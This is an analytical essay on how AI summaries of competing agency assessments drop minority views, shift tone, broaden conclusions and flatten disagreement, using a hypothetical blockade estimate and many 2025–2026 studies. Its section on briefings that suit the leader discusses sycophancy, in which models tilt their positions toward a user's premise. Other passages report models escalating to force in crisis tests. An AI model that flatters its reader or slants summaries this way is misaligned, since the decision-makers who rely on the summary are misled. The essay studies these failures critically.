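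The formatting step did the most to carry the error up the chain of command. Until recently, producing a standard intelligence report took trained people, and readers could reasonably assume that those people had weighed the sources. AI makes it easy to produce the same format without that work. The format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, as Schuler puts it, and commanders could not tell from the page that one person had relied on one chatbot. The analyst's second use of AI made a guess look like a fact, much as edits to the 2002 white paper on Iraq had made estimates look like facts, and a chatbot can do this in seconds.

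Combining sources can also hide how weak they are. Suppose the fifth agency in the blockade example bases its 70 percent estimate on an intercepted phrase that might refer to an exercise, and on public notices closing two ports, possibly for repairs. If a briefing combines these as "intercepts and port closures indicate preparations for a blockade", each clue seems to confirm the other. A reader who saw the clues separately, with their innocent explanations, would be much less convinced.

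But there were no rival assessments of the ship, so no summarizer had the chance to drop one. The chatbot made a false claim about cargo, which doesn't show whether a model would keep a lone agency's estimate in a fifty-word briefing. The case also gives no error rate. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026), CNN's sources said that comparable mistakes had happened before, without saying how many. People also had chances to stop this mistake earlier. The analyst could have checked the answer against the manifest, and commanders could have asked for the sources before they sent up aircraft. CNN found no single standard in the military and intelligence agencies for verifying what AI produces.

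Another case from the same war is closer to the custodian's problem because accurate information was lost. An American missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people. The Decoder, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, reported that an analyst had noted that the site was a school, but the note went unseen because the military's computer systems did not connect. Critics blamed AI, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans. If the account of the note is right, one person knew the decisive fact and the people choosing targets did not, as with the fifth agency in the blockade example.

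### George's six tasks

A summarizer can balance the advisers' resources only within the briefing. If its instructions call for equal space, the argument for 70 percent gets as many lines as the argument the other four agencies share. That is a gain, and Robert Cutler needed a rule to get something like it. Outside the briefing, the four agencies keep their other advantages. Wide access to chatbots might narrow one gap, since an agency with six analysts can now produce papers as polished as an agency with sixty, but it doesn't help an agency that lacks the leader's trust or allies in Congress.

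A summarizer could do part of the work of strengthening a weak advocate. Asked for the best case for 70 percent, a model will write one at once. The ship report is a reason to be careful with this, because the same fluency makes poor evidence look good. George's custodian would lend the fifth agency some analysts, who might find more evidence or discover that there isn't any, and a better-written paper does neither. An argument that a model produces on request also has the weakness George saw in the devil's advocate, that nobody in the room believes it enough to defend it when the leader pushes back.

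Summarizing does not include finding an adviser for an option that nobody supports. If no agency wants talks with the hostile state, no agency files a paper on talks, and the summarizer has nothing to condense. A chatbot can help if somebody asks it which options are missing, and Kristersson does a modest version of this when he asks whether to think the opposite. A custodian could also look for a legislator who has argued for talks, using something like Parlex, another of the Humphrey tools, which searches decades of parliamentary debate. Somebody would still have to invite the legislator and get them a hearing.

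AI could both help and hurt with new channels of information. It can search far more material than analysts can read, and a system that connected the military's databases might have brought up the note about the school. But George wanted several channels so that the leader could compare one account with another. The commanders who read the ship report seemed to have both public and secret evidence, but they had only one chatbot's answer. A summarizer could do better if instructed to name the source behind each claim. It could then show that two of the blockade papers cite the same intercept. If the papers leave out their sources, as secret papers often must, the summarizer cannot detect that the four low estimates share one.

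The ship report needed independent evaluation and nearly didn't get it. A second AI system could compare a paper's claims with its source documents and list unsupported assumptions, which might have caught the error before the planes took off. It would have to be a different model, or at least have different inputs, because a model that repeats its own mistake can seem to confirm it. Human evaluators are scarce. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI projects, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that he could barely fill such jobs in 2017. Defense One (2026) reported a related worry that deferring to models could discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions.

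Watching the whole process for malfunctions is still a job for people, though some malfunctions leave traces that software could find. A program comparing drafts of the 2002 Iraq estimate could have flagged the move of the uranium dissent to an annex. A model with access to the cables of early November 1950 could have reminded Dean Acheson's staff of the alarm they had felt two weeks before, if somebody had written it down. But when advisers settle their differences over lunch, there is no record to search. And a model that detects a malfunction can only report it. Somebody then has to tell a cabinet secretary to reopen the question, and Destler doubted that even a human custodian would have the authority to do that.

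## What do AI summaries of competing views leave out?

A summarizer that passes on other people's views can fail by leaving one out, and in the blockade example this could change the leader's decision. The leader would not mobilize based on the average of all five estimates, 30 percent, or the average of the four low ones, 20 percent. But the leader may have reason to trust the fifth agency more than the others, perhaps because it alone has a source inside the hostile state's navy. A leader who gives half the weight to the fifth agency's 70 percent and half to the average of the other four arrives at 45 percent and mobilizes.

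The dissent needs less than half the weight to change the decision. If it gets a weight of w and the majority's average gets the rest, the combined estimate is 20 + 50w percent, which passes one in three once w exceeds about 0.27. A plain average of the five already gives the dissent 0.2, so the decision depends on whether the fifth agency deserves slightly more than an equal share of trust. That judgement belongs to the leader, who can't make it after reading only "about 20 percent".

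The briefing can also leave out part of a view. If it says that "one agency is more concerned" but omits the 70, the leader can't do the calculation. If it includes the 70 but not the reason for it, the leader has no basis for choosing a weight.

Tests on real policy briefings are lacking. Researchers have measured what summaries leave out of citizens' opinions, parliamentary debates, company filings, medical records and film reviews, but these do not closely resemble competing analyses from several agencies on a policy question such as a blockade.

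### From the agencies' files to the briefing

A dissent can be lost before the model reads anything. If the fifth agency's paper sits on a more highly classified network than the others, nobody may be able to give it to the summarizer, and the finished briefing will show no gap. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, found a similar problem in disaster reports. Two DeepSeek models wrote daily situation reports on events such as Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, using samples of up to 400 of that day's tweets. On a checklist of 15 kinds of information found in professional reports, the best machine reports on Idai scored about as well as those by humanitarian organizations. But across the three main disasters, the machine reports reproduced only 5.4 to 11 percent of the official figures published the same day.

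The tweets mostly lacked those figures, so a better model could not have fixed the problem. A search for matching numbers found fewer than 20 percent of the figures in the tweets, and when Kumar checked 25 of the matches by hand, only 4 referred to the same thing.

When there are too many documents to read, software chooses among them. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a paper on AI forecasts made from news, describes a typical process. The model writes five search queries, the software finds the 20 articles closest in meaning to them, and the model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6. It keeps at most ten that score 4 or more, or in a stricter version at most five that score 5 or more, and condenses those into bullet points. A lone dissent can be dropped at any of these steps. If the fifth agency's evidence is a paper about dredging contracts and port repairs, a search for "blockade"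 may not find it.

Systems that do their own searching can also cite a document without reading it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited.

The order of the documents given to a model may matter. Early models often overlooked material in the middle of a long input. GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 percentage points when the document with the answer was in the middle. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the answer in one of 20 documents and varied that document's position from first to last. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only 2.1 points between its best and worst positions, and DeepSeek-V4's by 2.7. The accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, varied by 6.8 points. Accuracy varied even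 less when a model reasoned at length before answering.

Each question in these tests has one right answer somewhere in the input. A summarizer usually has no such question and has to choose what to include. The results on input order are mixed for summaries, since order mattered in European Parliament debates but not in collections of citizens' opinions.

The model also merges similar claims. Most summarizing consists of this, and it is harmless when five papers make the same point, but not when the similarity is superficial. For example, "All five agencies see some risk of a blockade" is true but leaves out the only fact that could change the decision. Academic peer review raises a similar problem, because an editor often has three or four conflicting expert reports. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for scientists, language models asked to combine such reports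 often write diluted compromises when the reviewers fundamentally disagree.

Repetition gives a view extra weight. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models read tables with conflicting facts about a made-up person, such as one table from a government registry and one from social media. The models ranked sources by credibility, but could depart from that ranking when two social media tables agreed, or even when the same table appeared twice. An adjustment to counter the effect of mere repetition helped but did not fully restore the ranking.

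Models partly discount repeated evidence, though. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) compared paraphrases of one document with different documents, and found that further paraphrases soon stopped making much difference. When Llama 3.1 70B had started from one document on each side, redundant additions changed its answer less often, but still sometimes. So if the four agencies with low estimates all paraphrase one intercepted message, their agreement will probably influence a summarizer less than four independent findings would, but it may still have more influence than it should.

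Finally, length limits force summaries to leave material out. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects judgments of financial documents. They used 300 sections from large American companies' quarterly filings, in which managers discuss the results, and 297 transcripts of calls with investors. Models compressed each document to a fixed number of bullet points, about 4 percent of the original length. Two other models then read either the original or the summary and judged whether the outlook was bullish, neutral or bearish.

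When the judging models read summaries by GPT-5.4 mini instead of the originals, their verdict changed for 31.5 percent of the filings. Some of these changes were noise, but the verdict changed only 7.0 percent of the time when the models reread the original.

Lee and colleagues also sorted the facts in each document into headline facts, which carried the main message, and context facts, which were the caveats, comparisons and offsetting points that qualified it. Context made up 25 percent of the facts in the filings but only 9 percent of those in the summaries. Adding the missing context back restored the original verdict in 37 percent of the cases where it had flipped, compared with 16 to 19 percent for adding the same number of random or boilerplate facts. The investor calls were shorter, so more of their content fit under the limit, and they lost much less context.

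In a briefing on the blockade, the majority's estimate would be the headline and the dissent an offsetting point. The fifty-word limit is a poor reason to drop the figures, since all five take up only about seven words. The fifth agency's reasons need more room, so a summary is more likely to omit them.

Chance also matters. *The Corroboration Illusion* ran the same small forecasting model twice on the same material, changing only the random choices, and the probability moved by 6 percentage points on average. A shift of that size would take the leader from 30 percent to 36 percent, past the threshold for mobilizing.

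### Minority views among citizens

The closest measurement of what happens to minority views comes from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), a study of public opinion. The researchers asked 300 Americans ten questions, on subjects such as tariffs, tipping and refugees, and collected 3,000 written opinions. Eighteen models then summarized samples of 10 to 300 opinions on a single question.

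To learn how well a summary represented people, the researchers recruited 4,500 more participants. Each wrote an opinion, read a summary on the same question, rated from 1 to 5 how much it reflected their own perspective, and compared it with a second summary. The researchers converted both kinds of answer to a single scale from 0 to 1 and trained a small model to predict the scores. They then used the model to score every summary against every opinion that had gone into it.

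The researchers used software to identify the roughly one-tenth of opinions that differed most in meaning from their neighbours. Across all models and questions, these opinions scored about 0.036 lower on representativeness than the rest. For opinions picked at random, the gap was about 0.001. The gap for unusual opinions was similar in every model, ranging from 0.031 to 0.040.

The factor of 34 shows that the gap is not an accident of sampling, but it doesn't show that the gap is large. Since the 0-to-1 scale covers eight points, 0.036 amounts to about 0.29 of a point on the original 1-to-5 rating. Every unusual opinion might be represented slightly worse than a common one. Alternatively, nine in ten unusual opinions might be represented as well as common ones, while the tenth is left out of the summary and its score falls from 4 to 1. The second possibility is the blockade problem, and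 the average cannot distinguish it from the first.

The judge's scores also contain a lot of error. They correlated with people's own ratings at about 0.5, which is far better than the best general-purpose model (about 0.2) but still imprecise. If the judge is bad at recognizing unusual opinions, it would exaggerate the gap.

It also matters whether a minority view is unusual for its conclusion or for its reasons. On the tariff question, the software looked for unusual opinions separately among supporters, opponents and the undecided. It found, for example, one person who liked tariffs because they restart conversations about race. That person reached a common conclusion for an unusual reason, whereas the fifth agency's conclusion is itself unusual. A second test, which asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, came a little closer to the agency's situation.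 Those who said yes scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs, or almost two-thirds of a point, but only about 0.02 lower on how AI had changed their lives. The two methods identified almost entirely different people.

### Who is missing from parliamentary summaries

A parliamentary debate is more like George's system than a survey is, because named advocates answer one another. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) used five models to summarize 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, drawing on 1,242 speeches. Another model, Qwen3, read only the summaries and listed everything they attributed to each speaker. Software compared each list with the original speech and scored it from 0 to 1. Speakers missing from a summary scored 0. Three human annotators checked a sample of Qwen3's extractions and judged them accurate 96 percent of the time.

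The researchers fitted a curve to the scores to see how they depended on when a person spoke. The published curve gives roughly these values when a model summarizes the whole debate in one step:

| Summarizing model | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
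| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Only GPT-5 came close to treating speakers alike. With Claude Sonnet 4, a speaker in the middle of a debate scored less than half as much as the opening speaker. The two smallest models left out many middle speakers completely.

Cunningham and colleagues told models to "give equal attention to all speakers", but this had no significant effect on any model's order bias. GPT-5's summaries got worse with the instruction, and the fitted score for an opening speaker fell from 0.50 to 0.32. Summarizing each speech separately and then combining the results reduced the bias.

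The Claude models' summaries also represented speakers of languages other than English less well, though language had a weaker effect than speaking order. The gap remained even when the model worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that the translations had lost some of the original meaning, since the Parliament often translated through a third language. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring software, which is less reliable in languages with little text to learn from.

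Most models also represented parties left of centre more completely than the others, mainly by including more of their speeches. They did not attribute many more false statements to the disadvantaged parties. Phi-4's bias appeared only after the researchers reduced the order effect, because until then the model had been leaving out too many speakers from every party.

A test on news articles found a different pattern. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models a balanced mix of left, centre and right coverage, so a fair summary would draw about a third from each. The centre's share was between 4 and 22 percent. Smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 leaned left, and the largest version of Google's Gemma 3 leaned right, with 66 percent of its output on that side. The two studies measured different things, and neither proves that summaries will underrepresent any particular side. But because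 the lean varied by model, an office that switches models may change which advisers its briefings underrepresent, without anyone having decided to.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

The problem of position is mostly solved, at least for the largest summarizers when the task is to find a specific answer in English. Omission in general is less well solved.

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested models on questions about patients' records, for which clinicians had marked the facts that supported each answer. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, including 78 percent of those facts, while GPT-5.4 included 72 percent and the weakest system 28 percent. The answers also contained so much unneeded material that at most 63 percent of what a system wrote matched the clinicians' answers. A tight length limit is therefore not the only reason models leave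 things out. Lin and Welch (2026) also report in *OmitEHR* that omission is now the most common failure in AI summaries of medical records.

Singha Roy and colleagues looked for missing counterevidence, which is closer to the loss of a dissent. They studied long research reports that AI systems had written from many sources. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched the report's cited documents for support, and another searched them for anything that limited or contradicted it. A model then graded the conclusion from 1 to 5 by how much contrary evidence it omitted or understated. A grade of 3 or more meant that the conclusion was materially misleading.

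Depending on the set of questions, 25 to 27 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions got a 3 or worse, meaning they were firmer than the system's own sources allowed. The figure was 45 to 54 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93 percent for Google's Gemini Deep Research, which also cited the most documents and wrote the longest reports. These systems were all current in 2026, so a model's release year is a poor guide to how much it will leave out.

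None of these 2026 tests repeats the 2025 measurement of minority opinions, so it is unclear whether that particular gap has narrowed.

### From three hundred opinions to five assessments

A set of agency papers is in some ways easier to summarize than a public consultation. A model can read all five papers in full, and each has a named source. The dissenting view appears in one paper in five, compared with about one in ten opinions in the opinion study, and a percentage is easier to copy than a sentiment. But a small set of documents doesn't guarantee a good summary. In the opinion study, summaries of ten opinions got the lowest average scores, and the scores rose until the models had about a hundred.

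Film critics are a better stand-in for agencies than survey respondents, since they are few, practised at giving reasons and often in open disagreement. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) had models combine reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes. For about 40 percent of the films, critics directly contradicted each other on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the acting. An AI judge scored from 1 to 10 how well each summary showed such contrasts. GPT-5 scored 6.7 and Qwen3-14B scored 6.4, while the smallest Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 1.2. The researchers saw the same pattern when they read the summaries of 50 films themselves, with GPT-5 setting out the majority and minority views separately and the Llama models often dropping the disagreement.

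This is encouraging for the blockade example. A strong model given five short papers, each with one number, would probably report the 70 percent. But critics who disagree about a film do not claim to know something the others don't, and omitting a review rarely changes anyone's decision. The results are worse with peer reviewers, who sometimes do know something the others don't. *AI for Auto-Research* describes the diluted compromises. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) proposes giving more weight to the reviews that a model judges more reliable, but warns that this could play down a lone reviewer who has spotted a real flaw.

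The work closest to intelligence assessment is *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of systems that analyze publicly available information. Its standard requires traceable claims, sound confidence levels, visible disagreements between sources and review by an analyst. None of the studies it covers shows a language model meeting that standard in full. In one study, models could draft structured reports, but none produced acceptable reports on who was behind a complex cyberattack.

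Five agency papers also contain far more than five claims. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, the doubt about African uranium was a short passage on one supporting point. Among individual claims, a dissent like this is as rare as the unusual opinions in the citizens' study, and the claim it disputes may appear several times in different agencies' words. The investment summaries lost this sort of material most often. So a summarizer is likely to keep the fifth agency's 70 percent estimate and lose a note on page 40 saying that two of the other four agencies doubt the report behind their own low estimates.

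## How do AI summaries change what they keep, and do readers follow?

A briefing can include the fifth agency's 70 percent estimate and still mislead the leader about it. It may make the warning sound routine, stretch it beyond what the agency claimed, blend the dissent into the majority's view, or replace the number with a vaguer word. Researchers have studied changes in tone and scope in some detail, but they have studied false agreement and lost uncertainty much less. Tests on real policy briefings are lacking for all four problems, so the evidence comes mostly from product reviews, news and scientific papers.

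### Changes of tone

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which four models summarized 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 broadcast news interviews. A fifth model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and summary as positive, negative or neutral. For the reviews, the summary's label differed from the original's in 14.5 to 16 percent of cases with GPT-3.5 and two Llama models, and in 34.5 percent with Phi-3, a very small Microsoft model. For the interviews, the labels differed in 22 to 26 percent of cases with all four models.

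Most of these changes were small, and nearly all moved a text into or out of neutral. Complete reversals between positive and negative occurred in at most 4 percent of the review summaries and under 1 percent of the interview summaries. Some of the changes may not be errors. In one review, a customer likes a tablet's apps and wallpapers but complains about its storage and is returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, and many readers would say the summary was right.

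These models were old even in 2025. A later version of the study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), covered more models and put the average rate of change at 26.4 percent, up from 21.9. It added Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B, among others, which are newer than the original four. The average doesn't show which models raised the figure, but it gives no sign that newer ones preserve tone better. When Alessa and colleagues told one Llama model not to alter the sentiment of the text, its rate changed little, going from 14.5 to 15.2 percent on reviews and from 21.9 to 21.0 percent on interviews.

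In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test of political slant on stronger models. They asked nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for faithful summaries of 1,000 news articles, which were already labelled left, centre or right in equal numbers. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled the summaries, and its label matched the article's only 38 to 44 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. In most of the mismatches, Gemini labelled the summary of a left or right article as centre.

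Gemini is a poor instrument for measuring this apparently strong drift to the middle. When it labelled whole articles in another part of the study, it matched the existing labels about 47 percent of the time. Even a perfect summary might not have scored higher, so summarizing may account for only a few points of the drift. The instructions had a much larger effect. When GPT-5 was told to write from the left, Gemini labelled its summaries left 89 percent of the time.

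A summary can also attribute an attitude to someone who never expressed it. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) studied summaries of interviews with Americans about their lives. One Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities with few good experiences of white people, and a model's summary called this a "hatred for white people". Another summary said a man's whole life revolved around addiction and left out his early success at school. Telling a model the speaker's race and gender also changed the themes it picked out. A summarizer is normally told which agency wrote each paper, so it could interpret the same sentence differently depending on whether it came from the Army or the diplomats, though nobody has tested this.

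In the blockade briefing, the likely harm is a loss of urgency. "One agency puts the chance at 70 percent after seeing ships load mines" and "one agency takes a higher view (70 percent)" contain the same number, but the leader is much more likely to call the agency after reading the sentence about mines.

### Conclusions that grow broader

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the source texts, 200 scientific abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a claim. It can drop the quantity, so that a finding about the patients in one trial becomes a finding about patients in general. It can also change a result from the past tense to the present, or turn it into advice.

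Suppose the fifth agency writes that two of the hostile state's four naval bases loaded mines in March. The summary "The hostile state's navy is loading mines" extends the claim from two bases to the whole navy and from March to the present. "The leader should prepare for a mined strait" turns the claim into advice, which George did not want from a custodian.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, 46 of DeepSeek's summaries had one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of Llama 3.3 70B's. Depending on the instructions, broad conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in these three models' summaries than in the originals. An instruction not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models that received it, with DeepSeek's count rising from 46 to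 87.

The Claude models did better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count fell from 31 to 24 with the accuracy instruction, and Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between any Claude model's summaries and the originals. That doesn't rule out a difference, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count was 40, twice that of the originals, and the gap narrowly missed statistical significance.

Experts had already summarized the full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and their conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (95 percent confidence interval 3.1 to 7.7).

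The test is strict, since a change to the present tense is often harmless. The human benchmark is also favorable to people, because, as Peters and Chin-Yee point out, these experts write for other experts, and a press office might exaggerate more. When officials cut "we judge" from the 2002 white paper on Iraq, they changed intelligence judgments in the same way the models changed medical ones. The models date from early 2025 or before, but the 2026 tests by Singha Roy and colleagues showed that newer systems still have the problem.

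Peters and Chin-Yee suspect, but did not test, that training is partly to blame, because the people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones to hedged ones. They found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower with the randomness setting at zero than at 0.7, which is often assumed to be ChatGPT's default. An office that runs its own system can choose that setting, but someone using a chatbot usually cannot.

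### Conflicts that disappear

The five blockade papers leave open whether the chance of a blockade is nearer 20 percent or 70. A summarizer can create a false consensus by averaging the figures, siding with the majority, or writing a sentence that all five agencies would accept, such as "a blockade is possible but not imminent". The last is the hardest to catch because no agency would call the sentence wrong.

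People write such sentences too. In 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by its Soviet-backed neighbours was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior officials involved, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. He recalled in a 1964 essay that their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, although they had all approved the wording.

There is less direct evidence on models. GPT-5 did well with film critics, but that may not carry over to agencies. Critics contradict one another plainly, and a model can hardly miss that one praised the acting and another disliked it. Agencies often disagree less openly, through a choice of verb or a doubt in a footnote, which is easier to smooth over.

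Summaries can also understate a disagreement without merging the papers. If the drift to the centre that Kennedy and colleagues reported is real, a model that summarizes two opposed papers separately will move each toward the middle. The leader would still see both views, but they would be closer together than in the original papers. The majority's calm paper would be summarized as "some risk" and the fifth agency's alarm as "elevated risk". Summarizing each paper separately reduced order bias in the parliamentary debates, but it would not prevent this drift.

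Asking for balance may not help either, because balance can mean taking a middle position or showing opposing positions side by side. When Kennedy and colleagues asked for centrist summaries, which is the first meaning, Gemini labelled about 90 percent or more of each model's summaries as centre. George wanted the leader to see the opposing positions side by side, and a text that does this has to include some sentences that are not in the middle.

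The reverse error is also possible. If four agencies estimate a 20 percent chance of a blockade by June and the fifth estimates a 70 percent chance by the end of next year, their estimates do not conflict. A summary that drops the dates would make them appear to conflict, and the leader might spend the meeting trying to resolve the difference.

### What "unlikely" covers

American intelligence analysts have an official vocabulary for probability. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their standards, ties seven terms to ranges of percentages. The blockade figures fall into it like this:

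| Term | Range (percent) | Figures from the blockade example |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5 | |
| Very unlikely | 5–20 | One agency's 15 |
| Unlikely | 20–45 | Majority's average, 20; average of all five, 30; leader's threshold, 33 |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55 | Average with half the weight on the fifth agency, 45 |
| Likely | 55–80 | Fifth agency's 70 |
| Very likely | 80–95 | |
| Almost certain | 95–99 | |

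The ranges share their end points, so 45 percent also counts as "unlikely". The word therefore covers both the majority's 20 percent and the reweighted 45 percent. The leader's threshold for mobilizing is one in three, almost exactly in the middle of the range, so the leader would mobilize at 45 percent but not at 20. "A blockade is unlikely" would be accurate in either case but would not help the leader decide.

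The scale was meant only to give readers a rough idea of how likely an event is, so a leader whose threshold falls inside one of its ranges needs the number. A summarizer also might not follow the scale. Unless its instructions include the directive's definitions, a model uses "unlikely" the way the word appears in its training text, which may differ from the directive's definition.

The quality of the evidence matters as well as the likelihood of the event. The fifth agency might write "70 percent, with low confidence", because its estimate rests on one source in the hostile state's navy. Under the directive, analysts should not put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. A summarizer may combine them to fit a fifty-word limit. "One agency has low confidence that a blockade is coming" turns a high estimate based on thin evidence into something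 close to a low estimate.

We lack direct measurements of how often models replace numbers with words or drop a level of confidence. The nearest evidence is that models drop qualifiers when they summarize scientific research. Peters and Chin-Yee also cite earlier research in which training on people's ratings made models express unwarranted confidence or hedge less. Agencies' caveats are unlikely to survive much better than scientists'.

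### Leanings by country and toward force

A summarizer might also slant a briefing because the model favours some countries or some kinds of action. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 for such preferences. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI inserted different countries into 400 expert-written scenarios. This produced 66,473 questions in which the models chose what the country should do.

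When the only options were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, Russia or India. With a third option available, the smaller Llama 3.1 chose force 26 percentage points more often than the larger version.

Jensen and colleagues say that these questions have no correct answers, so the results show differences between models, not mistakes. They tested only in English. Not every country appeared in the same scenarios, but a rerun with only the shared scenarios gave similar results. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026) describes the study's later expansion to eight models. All eight recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia, according to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy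 Decision*.

Later work examined how models handle decisions about nuclear weapons. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* describes a comparison of seven American and Chinese models. DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10 percent of crisis scenarios, and DeepSeek and Qwen threatened to use them about 20 percent of the time. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. None chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure.

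All of these tests asked models to decide or advise, but a model that would recommend force may still summarize a cautious paper accurately. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) describes a test closer to summarizing, based on UN Security Council records. Four models wrote neutral headlines about failed draft resolutions. They also wrote slanted headlines that deliberately showed each of the five permanent members in a good or bad light. Software measured which slanted headlines the neutral ones resembled more.

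Across five tests, the models leaned against China and Russia and toward the United States, Britain and France. The differences in the headline test were consistent but smaller than in some of the others. In one of those other tests, Choi and colleagues falsely told models that a veto had blocked a resolution and asked which country had cast it. The answers concentrated on Russia, but Russia has cast more vetoes than any other member since the Cold War, so it was a reasonable guess even without bias. The four models were also modest, such as GPT-4o-mini.

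If a lean like this entered the blockade briefing, it would probably affect how the briefing described the hostile state's intentions. Where five papers describe "naval exercises near the strait", the summarizer might write "rehearsals". The effect would depend on which state was hostile, and an American office might not notice the change, since the new wording would match what many of its staff already believed.

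### Briefings that suit the leader

Human aides learn what a leader wants to hear, and a model can too, from its instructions, earlier conversations or the wording of the leader's questions. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy. In a briefing, sycophancy would cause the most trouble when the leader had already made up their mind.

The evidence is indirect. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports how ten models' stated positions changed when a question contained a political premise from one side or the other. In multiple-choice answers on a five-point scale, Qwen 3.6 27B's position moved by 1.26 points between the two premises, and Command A's by 0.37. Those models were asked for a position, whereas a summarizer works from the agencies' papers, which should limit such shifts. Still, a leader could easily ask a summarizer "Why is the blockade threat exaggerated?",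 which contains this kind of premise.

Subbiah and colleagues varied personal details in a summarizing task, but those details described the speaker, not the reader. None of these studies gave a model the same conflicting papers twice and changed only the intended reader. So it is an open question whether a summarizer would give a hawkish president and a dovish one the same account of the fifth agency.

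### Do readers follow the slant?

The team that measured changes of tone also tested their effect on readers. In UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, against 52 percent for those who read the originals. The researchers had picked examples in which the summary drastically changed the tone, so the experiment shows that a large distortion can change a choice, but not how often ordinary summaries do so.

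Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, ran a larger and more careful experiment with 2,004 American adults. Each participant saw a page of search results on raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same twelve results, four stressing benefits, four stressing harms and four neutral. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms. GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the results on the page, so they added no information.

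Compared with people who saw no summary, readers still shifted their attitudes by about 0.4 of a point on a six-point scale in the direction their summary leaned. Summaries of harms also changed support for related policies, but summaries of benefits had no clear effect on it. Harms summaries affected attitudes more when they appeared at the top of the page than in the middle. Benefits summaries were more persuasive to people who knew little about the topic or trusted AI more in general.

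This partly resembles the situation of a leader who has all five assessments on the desk with a slanted briefing on top, but participants could not open the results, and the whole study took them less than five minutes. A leader with an hour to read the full papers might resist the slant better, while one who had only the briefing would have less information to check it against.

Summaries with no deliberate slant have smaller effects. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which people read ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events. PsyPost reports that, on a scale where higher numbers mean more liberal views, their opinions averaged 3.57, against 3.47 for people who read Wikipedia. The difference is slight and would matter mainly to readers already close to a decision.

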